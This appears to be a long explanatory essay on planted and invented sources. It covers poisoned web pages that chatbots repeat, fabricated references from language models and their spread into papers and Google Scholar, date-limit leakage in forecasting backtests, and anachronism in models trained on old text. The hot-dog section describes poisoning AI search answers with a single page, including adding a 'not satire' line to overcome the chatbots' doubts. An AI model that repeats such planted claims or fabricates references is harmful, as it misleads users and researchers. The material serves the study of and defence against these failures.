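Osmanovic Thunström says her team consulted physicians and patients to keep the experiment as harmless as possible, and an invented eyelid complaint was a sensible choice. But the fake stayed in the medical literature for sixteen months, so a joke that any careful reader would see may not be a sufficient safeguard.

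### Twenty minutes on a personal website

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain described in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* how he did it with a single page on his own website. The page ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with Germain in first place, and based the ranking on a South Dakota championship that never took place. According to Newser, some of the competitors were invented and others were real colleagues who had agreed to appear.

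Germain wrote the article in 20 minutes. Within a day, Gemini, the AI summaries in Google's search results and ChatGPT were repeating it, but Anthropic's Claude was not. The chatbots sometimes noted that the page might be a joke, so Germain added a line saying that it was not satire. According to Futurism, this seemed to work, though a few more trials might have given a different result.

The question was a data void, so no genuine page competed with his. Harpreet Chatha, who runs a search-marketing consultancy, told the BBC that companies can use the same trick. A company can publish a list of the year's best waterproof shoes, put its own brand at the top, and expect Google and ChatGPT to cite it. If Chatha is right, this is more worrying than the hot dog example, because the trick works even when many other pages cover the same subject.

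### References with nothing behind them

A language model can also produce a reference without copying it from a page, because it has learned what references look like. The most detailed measurement is by Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked 26 models to supply it in full, with a PubMed number or a DOI (a permanent identifier that publishers register for an article). The models could not search the web. The researchers looked up every title the models gave in four indexes and checked possible matches by hand.

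Of 24,518 answers, 55.4 percent gave the title of a paper that none of the indexes contained. Another 12 percent named a real paper without an identifier that led to it, and 30.9 percent named a real paper with a working identifier. Even those references were often wrong about who wrote the paper:

| Model | Real paper with working identifier | Authors correct, among those |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% |
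| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.4% | 21.6% |
| Ministral 3B | 0% | none to check |

The models usually gave the right first author and then made up the coauthors. Claude Opus 4.6 did best overall, with every detail correct in 54.6 percent of its answers.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest overall rate of invention, at 10.2 percent, but it declined to answer 52.1 percent of the time. Of the references it supplied, 21.3 percent were invented, compared with about 13 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Still, declining is the right response when a model has no record to rely on, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only other model that declined more than occasionally.

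These figures are probably a poor guide to what people see when they use a chatbot that can search. The test allowed no search, and its newest model dates from May 2026. The passages were also unusual, because in 50 of the 69 the missing reference was one the researchers had already identified as fake in the published paper, so nobody knows whether a suitable paper exists. For the five models released in 2026, the share of invented references was 35.3 percent, which is below the average.

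The researchers also did not test whether the real papers supported the passages. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, consider citations of real papers that don't support the claim more common than invented ones and much harder to detect, because a program can look up a title but someone has to read the paper to check the claim.

### Libraries and archives

Librarians are often the first to discover invented references, since people ask them for the missing works. Retraction Watch describes a clinical librarian at the Royal Hallamshire Hospital in Sheffield who found what she called "a preposterous number" of nonexistent articles in the references of a paper in a Springer journal. When Retraction Watch asked the author about them, she sent a corrected list that contained more nonexistent sources, and then a third list with real ones.

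The International Committee of the Red Cross has issued a notice about invented references to documents in its archives. Such references are harder for archives to check than for libraries, because an article should have left traces in a journal's contents page and several indexes, while a letter in an archive may exist in one copy that nobody has catalogued individually. Suppose a chatbot makes up a 1974 letter about Marlow Bay's wells and tells a historian that it is in box 12 of the town's records. If the catalogue lists boxes but not letters, an archivist has to spend an hour searching the box for a letter the chatbot invented in a second, and even then the letter might have been misfiled.

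### How many reach published papers

Zhao and colleagues looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, first in two large databases and then in Google Scholar. Some references had always failed to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers measured how far the failure rate had risen above its level before ChatGPT, without labeling individual references as fake.

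By August 2025 the excess was 0.39 percent of references on the preprint server arXiv, 0.21 percent on bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in the biomedical journals of PubMed Central, and 1.91 percent on SSRN, which mostly holds social science and law. If the trend continued to December, these four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Most of the affected papers had only a few. Reviewers removed few of them, and 85.3 percent of the invented references in a sample of bioRxiv preprints were still in the journal version.

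These lower rates are consistent with the 55 percent in the laboratory, because researchers still choose most of their references themselves and some check what a model suggests. However, *GhostCite* (2026) reports a survey in which 41.5 percent of researchers admitted pasting in references unchecked, and 76.7 percent of reviewers did not check references thoroughly.

Counts that rely on flagging single references need more caution. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, a program flagged 464 suspect references, but the researchers could confirm only 30 as fake when they checked by hand. Their standard was strict, so a few more may have been fake. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examines AI survey papers. Its first version predicted that errors would accumulate from one survey to the next, but the re-audit put the rate of invented references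 at around 0.1 percent and dropped the prediction.

### An article with 43 citations and no text

In December 2025 Ben Williamson, who edits an education journal, received a manuscript citing "Education governance and datafication", an article he had supposedly written in 2021. He explains in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026) that he never wrote it. Aaron Tay, a librarian, looked into the same title in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* and found that it had 43 citations in Google Scholar, which listed Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva as its authors. The title was believable because the two had written together on related subjects.

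Tay's explanation starts with how Google Scholar handles references. When a reference matches no document in its index, Google Scholar may create an entry from the reference alone, labelled as a citation. The entry has a title, authors and a citation count, but no abstract or text. This is useful for old printed books that are not online. But once a few papers cite a work that doesn't exist, a search for its title also returns an entry. Library software can turn that entry into a catalogue page with a button for ordering a copy. Other authors can then find a result with dozens of citations and cite it too.

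Chatbots that search can make the same mistake. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the article, and it replied that the article existed, offering as proof a page from another journal that had cited it. The paid version sometimes found a social media post by the real authors denouncing the reference, but its verdict varied with the prompt. By then, many pages supported the phantom article's existence and very few contradicted it.

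It is unclear where the invented reference began. Tay found papers citing it that were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and suspects that people created it by garbling a real title. But those papers came from very poor sources, and their dates may be false. The invented article is dated 2021, so a 2019 paper must either have cited a variant with another year or be misdated itself.

A later study, summarised in Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, examined 137 papers that cited the phantom article. It found references assembled from real authors, journals, dates and keywords, with duplicates in nearly 30 percent of cases. The many variants suggest that models often invented the article afresh, because authors copying from one another would tend to keep the details the same. But identical references don't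 prove copying, since a model can produce the same combination repeatedly.

Zhao and colleagues expect a second loop, in which new models learn false references from the papers they train on. The evidence for this is weak so far. When Topaz and colleagues gave models published passages that had contained a fake reference, the models almost never reproduced it. Tay also thinks any one fake is too rare in training data to have much effect. There is better evidence for copying through search, which Tay observed.

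Repeated citation can let an invented reference pass an audit. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title. They would probably have accepted "Education governance and datafication", so their estimate may miss the most widely cited invented references. They also found that Google Scholar entries existing only as citations have multiplied since 2024.

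A made-up reference written as a formatting example can also end up cited as a real source. *Education report calling for ethical AI use contains over 15 fake sources* describes a Canadian report that cited a 2008 film, *Schoolyard Games*, that the National Film Board, its supposed producer, says does not exist. The same citation appears in a University of Victoria guide to formatting references, with a warning on the first page that many of the guide's examples are fictitious. Anyone who searched for the exact wording would have found a university document containing it.

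### Checking a doubtful reference

The first check is to follow the reference to the cited work itself, because this separates a planted record from an invented one. A search result that mentions the work is not enough, and neither is a working DOI, which may belong to something else. In one answer that Topaz and colleagues examined, a real immunotherapy title came with the identifier of an economics paper. The first step of the audit in Data School's *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (2026) checked only that a DOI existed, so an invented title with another work's DOI would have passed. The Columbia University audit described in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* was stricter and compared the title registered under each identifier with the title in the reference.

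Software can do this part reliably. Tay describes research tools that search a fixed database and have the model write only a code for each document it used. An ordinary program checks the code and fills in the reference from the database, so the model cannot make up an author. The bixonimania preprints would pass this check because they had real DOIs.

Reading the record catches many planted documents, and would have caught those preprints on their first page, but it can miss a forgery without such jokes. Automated checks of whether a source supports a claim don't help either, since the bixonimania preprint fully supported the sentence in Cureus.

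| Case | Does the reference lead to the work? | What a reader finds | Earliest trace | Independent support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bixonimania | yes | made-up patients and joke funders | a blog post by the inventor's team | none |
| Hot-dog ranking | yes | a plausible list | the winner's own website | none |
| "Education governance and datafication" | no | nothing | other papers' reference lists | none, and Williamson denies writing it |
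| *Schoolyard Games* | no | nothing | an example in a style guide, as far as is known | none, and the producer denies it |

Tracing a record to its earliest appearance helps expose both kinds of failure. For bixonimania, the trail leads to a blog post from March 2024, so references to the disease from 2023 are impossible. For Williamson's phantom, it leads only to more bibliographies, never to an article. Dates printed on the papers are weak evidence, as the citations supposedly from 2019 show. A web archive's capture is better evidence where one exists.

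The remaining check is whether anyone has confirmed the claim independently. By the end of 2024, two blog posts, two preprints, a journal article and several chatbots supported bixonimania, but all of them traced back to one team in Gothenburg, much as two archives' copies of Joy Reid's blog traced back to one crawl. A genuine new disease also has a single source when a doctor first reports it, so the lack of a second source doesn't prove fraud, and a reader has to check whether the first source can be reached. The bixonimania preprints listed the authors' employer as a university that does not exist, so a reader could not have reached them there.

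## Searching the web as it stood on a past date

Many researchers test how well AI models forecast events by running backtests, in which they ask about past events and let the model read only what existed beforehand. This avoids waiting weeks or months for outcomes, as they would with future events, but it requires knowing what was online on a given day.

Suppose a model has to estimate, as of 1 July 2025, the chance that Marlow Bay will close its fourth well by the end of the year, and the town closed it in September. The test is fair only if the model can find what a diligent reader could have found on 1 July, and nothing newer. A single page that mentions the closure lets the model look up the answer. Researchers therefore need a trustworthy record of the web on that day. The usual substitute is a search engine with a date limit.

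Several studies have suggested that models forecast about as well as people. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warned in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that such results are hard to trust, partly because later information can reach the model in many ways.

### How later information gets past a date limit

A search engine gives each page one date, which it estimates from clues such as the date printed on the page and the time its crawler first found the page. Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, point out that one date can't describe a page whose contents keep changing. For example, Yahoo Finance's page of past Apple share prices has an old address and an old date, but its table runs up to the present.

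*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) traces several such leaks. For a question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, the researchers limited the search to pages from before 11 November 2021. One result was a missile database that went online in 2017, but its owners had kept adding launches until 2023. Another was a 2016 article whose text contained no leak, but the site displayed a list of related articles beside it, including one about a launch in December 2023.

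Some dates are wrong. One page that gave its last update as 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, so a program that rechecked the printed date would still have accepted it. A page can also reveal an answer by what it omits. A CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war, which nearly settled a question about whether one would start by 2024.

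Search results can leak later information even when the pages are unaltered, because today's search engine ranks them. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got prominent results about US politics, although the date had no such association until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 gave prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic. Later events are the most likely cause of these rankings, though the researchers can't prove it. In Marlow Bay, articles from June that predicted the closure may have gained readers and links since September, and so rank above articles that predicted the well would stay open. A model that read only the top five results would then lean towards the right answer, even if none of those articles contained later facts.

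The choice of questions can also give away answers to the model. Nobody knew in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a researcher in 2025 includes that question in a test made up of questions with known outcomes, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found a similar flaw in at least 3.8 percent of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues.

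Finally, the model may have learned the outcome in training. Developers publish a model's knowledge cutoff, but only as guidance for users. OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, denied knowing of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its knowledge ran to November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. It may have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing the visit in October. A model's release date is a safer cutoff, because the developer can't have trained it on anything later.

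### How much leaks and what it does to scores

El Lahib and colleagues took 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and searched for each one with the date limit set to the day the question opened. They collected about 100 pages per question, and a language model judged whether each page contained information from after that day.

| Share of questions with at least one page that | Google | DuckDuckGo |
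|---|---|---|
| gave strong later evidence or the answer | 71% | 81% |
| gave the answer directly | 41% | 55% |

A forecasting system that reads ten pages would run into fewer leaks than these figures suggest. About a third of all the pages contained information from after the date limit. The share was over 46 percent for questions from 2021 and 2022 and about 27 percent for those from 2025, since newer pages have had less time to change. The judging model agreed with human labels on 76 percent of a test set, and most of its disagreements were by one step on the scale.

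The team then measured the effect on 93 yes-or-no questions for which Google had returned the answer. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. With clean pages the model scored 0.242, no better than it did without any pages. With pages that leaked strong evidence or the answer, it scored 0.108.

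*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the same 300 questions without search, with search limited by date, and with the same date limit plus a second model that removed results containing information from after that date. Scores are out of 100.

| Model | No search | Date limit and filter | Date limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45.5 | 56.1 | 72.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41.5 | 58.1 | 73.2 |
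| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42.2 | 60.8 | 73.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41.1 | 58.9 | 72.0 |

The filter lowered every score by at least 12.65 points. In the main test, which used the filter throughout, only 11 points separated the best of 27 model set-ups from the worst, so leaving out the filter can change a score by more than the difference between a strong model and a weak one. Leakage explains only part of the drop, because the filter removed about 60 percent of the results, including legitimate material such as schedules of future events.

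Simple arithmetic explains why the effect is so large. Suppose a model is right on 65 percent of questions when it has to forecast, a fifth of the questions leak, and the model gets 98 percent of those right. Then:

measured accuracy = 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 98 = 52 + 19.6 = 71.6 percent

The model seems 6.6 points better than it is. Leaks can also reverse a ranking. A second model that is right only 62 percent of the time without leaks, but searches more thoroughly, might find the answer to two fifths of the questions. It would score 0.6 × 62 + 0.4 × 98 = 76.4 percent and rank above the first model, which is the better forecaster. Working backwards from Ma and colleagues' scores, with the same 98 percent accuracy on leaked questions, gives a leak rate of 34 to 39 percent. That estimate is close to the 41 percent that El Lahib and colleagues found on Google, but it is probably too high because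 the filter also removed legitimate evidence.

Chai and colleagues report a larger gap, but for a different comparison. Five models scored 48 to 69 on 61 past questions when they could search today's whole web, and 23 to 35 when a filter removed later content. Because the first condition had no date limit, the gap measures the value of looking up answers rather than the failure of date limits.

### Safer tests and what they lose

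| Method | Remaining risk from the web | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots from a web archive | The nearest capture may be later than the date requested | Pages that no archive saved |
| Frozen collection of articles | Current search engines may influence the ranking | Sources outside the collection |
| Live search with a filter | Later facts that the filter misses | Honest pages that the filter rejects |
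| Questions not yet decided | None | Time, and the chance to repeat the test |

El Lahib and colleagues recommend time-stamped snapshots but did not test them. *TimeWarp* (2026), which builds its own copies of websites for testing agents, explains why the Wayback Machine is awkward for this purpose. An agent gets an error when it follows a link to a page nobody saved, and the Internet Archive limits how fast anyone can request pages. A test program must also check each page's capture time, because the Wayback Machine may return a September capture when the program requests one from 1 July. Wikipedia is easier to use because it stores every revision with its time.

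Frozen collections avoid both problems by storing the articles in advance. *FutureSim* (2026) uses 7.36 million stored news articles from 141 sources because its developers found faults in a commercial search service's date filter. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) uses a larger collection of 20.1 million news pages that Common Crawl saved before 1 July 2026, plus 684 Wikipedia revisions. It ranks results using only word statistics from the collection, so a page's later popularity can't raise its rank.

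Wang and colleagues also measured what such a collection misses. Eight models each answered 287 questions with the frozen collection, filtered live search, both or neither. The frozen collection alone gave about four fifths of the improvement that the two sources gave together. It fell short on technology, health and culture, probably because companies and regulators, not newspapers, publish the decisive pages on those topics. Filtered live search did slightly better than the collection for all eight models, by 0.3 to 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Better coverage or a few leaks could explain the gap, but it is too small for leaks to have mattered much.

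Their filter was a language model that was given neither the question nor the answer. It withheld 16 percent of 302,561 pages, including any whose timing remained unclear. When the team repeated 3,087 decisions with more computing effort, they found later information in only 14 pages that had passed. Chai and colleagues' filter is given the answer, which helps it spot leaks but can also make it reject good forecasts. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which it blocked a prediction of an award nomination, published two days before the announcement, because the prediction was right.

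*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that also cuts off data such as share prices at the forecast date and blocks the sites that settle each question. Some leaks will still remain. Ma and colleagues found later facts in 137 of 10,000 results that had passed their filter. A model that used all four of its permitted searches would receive about eight results after filtering. If leaks fell at random, about one attempt in ten would include at least one, though the leak might not be relevant to the question.

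A filter can also remove too much. If somebody updated a page after the forecast date, the filter removes the whole page, including original text that may have pointed to the wrong outcome. Paleka and colleagues note that losing such text makes the model look like a better forecaster than it would have been at the time.

Questions about the future avoid these problems. But researchers must wait for results, and they can't fairly compare a model tested in spring with one tested in autumn, because the questions differ. Carefully controlled backtests are therefore worth keeping for everyday development, with questions about the future as a check on them.

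### Collecting text from before chatbots

Developers who want training text that no chatbot wrote also have to decide which pages are old enough. In December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, the programmer and artist Kyle McDonald compared data from before 2022 to the steel that sensitive detectors need, according to *Why Pre-AI Content Could Become Media’s Most Valuable Asset* (2025). That steel was made before the first nuclear tests, because later steel can contain traces of fallout. The comparison is good, but an instrument can measure the radioactivity of steel, whereas detectors of machine-written text make many mistakes, so a collector has to rely largely on dates.

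A date printed on a page is the weakest evidence, because whoever controls the page can type any date, and the NATO page shows that dates can be wrong even when nobody seems to have faked them. A capture time is stronger because the crawler records it and it applies to the exact text stored, which is why Wang and colleagues could accept captures without reviewing each one.

A capture time still depends on the crawler's clock and the archive's honesty, as the altered snapshots at Archive.today showed. A cryptographic timestamp from the same period would reduce that dependence, but few collections have one. Relying only on capture times also excludes a great deal of genuine text, because a page written in 2015 but first crawled in 2024 looks just like a new page with a false date. Accepting printed dates would keep such pages, but it would also let in the fakes.

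### Language models trained only on old text

Some researchers go much further back and train "vintage" models only on text from before a chosen year, partly to study what people could have foreseen without hindsight. Asking a modern model to imitate the past is a poor alternative. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that a small model trained on books from 1880 to 1914 reproduced the style of the period much better than a current model, though its text was less coherent.

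No web crawler existed in 1914, so there are no capture times to use. Builders have to rely on the year printed in a book or listed in a catalogue, and both let in modern text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, yet it can describe Franklin Roosevelt's laws of the mid-1930s and has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. They attribute this to misdated documents and to later introductions or footnotes in old books. Older text-recognition software makes so many mistakes that a model learns only 30 percent as efficiently from its output as from human transcriptions. Newer AI-based software is more accurate but inserts modern facts into the transcriptions.

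In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) traced two leaks of later text to journals and other series. A library catalogue may date every volume of a series by the year the series began. A government series on mineral resources that started in 1882 therefore brought in a passage about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918, and the journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789, brought in the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

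A faulty dating method can include texts written after the cutoff while excluding many written before it. To build a model of Chinese text from before 1840, *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) first dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. The program mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, for the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The collection contained twentieth-century works but hardly anything from the Qing dynasty, which began in 1644. When Liu gave the resulting model a list of Qing reigns up to the one current in 1840, it correctly added the next reign, which began after the cutoff.

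### Finding modern text in an old collection

Searching for words that did not exist yet is the obvious way to detect text written after a given date, but it raises false alarms. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) collected 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918 and found "Stalin" as an ordinary surname in the 1914 press. Text-recognition software had misread the year 1289 as 1989, and a genuine text from 1908 mentioned a loan running until 1968. Kocur therefore required several signs together, such as late dates combined with modern spelling.

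A modern book without modern words passes such tests, so Kocur also checked where doubtful scans came from. Kocur found 13 from lending collections that hold modern editions and 27 user uploads without a rights statement. The catalogue's date field had flagged none of the 40. Some later text also came from a library of transcribed literature. The part that is certainly later makes up 0.04 percent of the whole corpus, and counting every doubtful translation and late work raises this to at most 0.38 percent.

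Liu's second attempt used a language model to date each book from its title, catalogue category and opening characters, then deleted passages with late names or dates. A search for those same names found almost nothing, which showed only that the deletion had worked. Liu then searched for signs that the cleaning had not used, and found at least four books from after 1840 and a medical classic that still contained 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

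Researchers also test the finished model for knowledge of events after its cutoff. Luo and colleagues asked vintage models about 1,744 historical events and counted how often they gave correct details that were not in the question. For events after the cutoff, talkie did so 0.9 percent of the time, and the most affected version of the team's own model did so 0.6 percent of the time. But for events they should have known, the rates were only 53 and 20 percent. If the models recalled leaked events as readily as legitimate ones, about 2 and 3 percent of later events appeared in their training text. The true shares could be higher, because a model is less likely to recall a fact that appeared on only a few pages, or lower, if some correct answers were lucky guesses.

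Another test measures how hard it is for a model to predict texts about each year. Measured against a modern model, accounts of events after 1840 were about 38 percent harder for Liu's model to predict than accounts of events up to 1820. Other modern models showed almost no such rise. The difficulty climbed gradually from a low point in the 1770s instead of jumping at 1840. Liu links the rise before 1840 to the court chronicles in the collection, which stop at 1820. The test therefore shows how well the training text covers each period, but not the exact year it ends, and it can miss a small amount of later material. None of Liu's tests on the model revealed the late books and notes that the search of the collection had already found.
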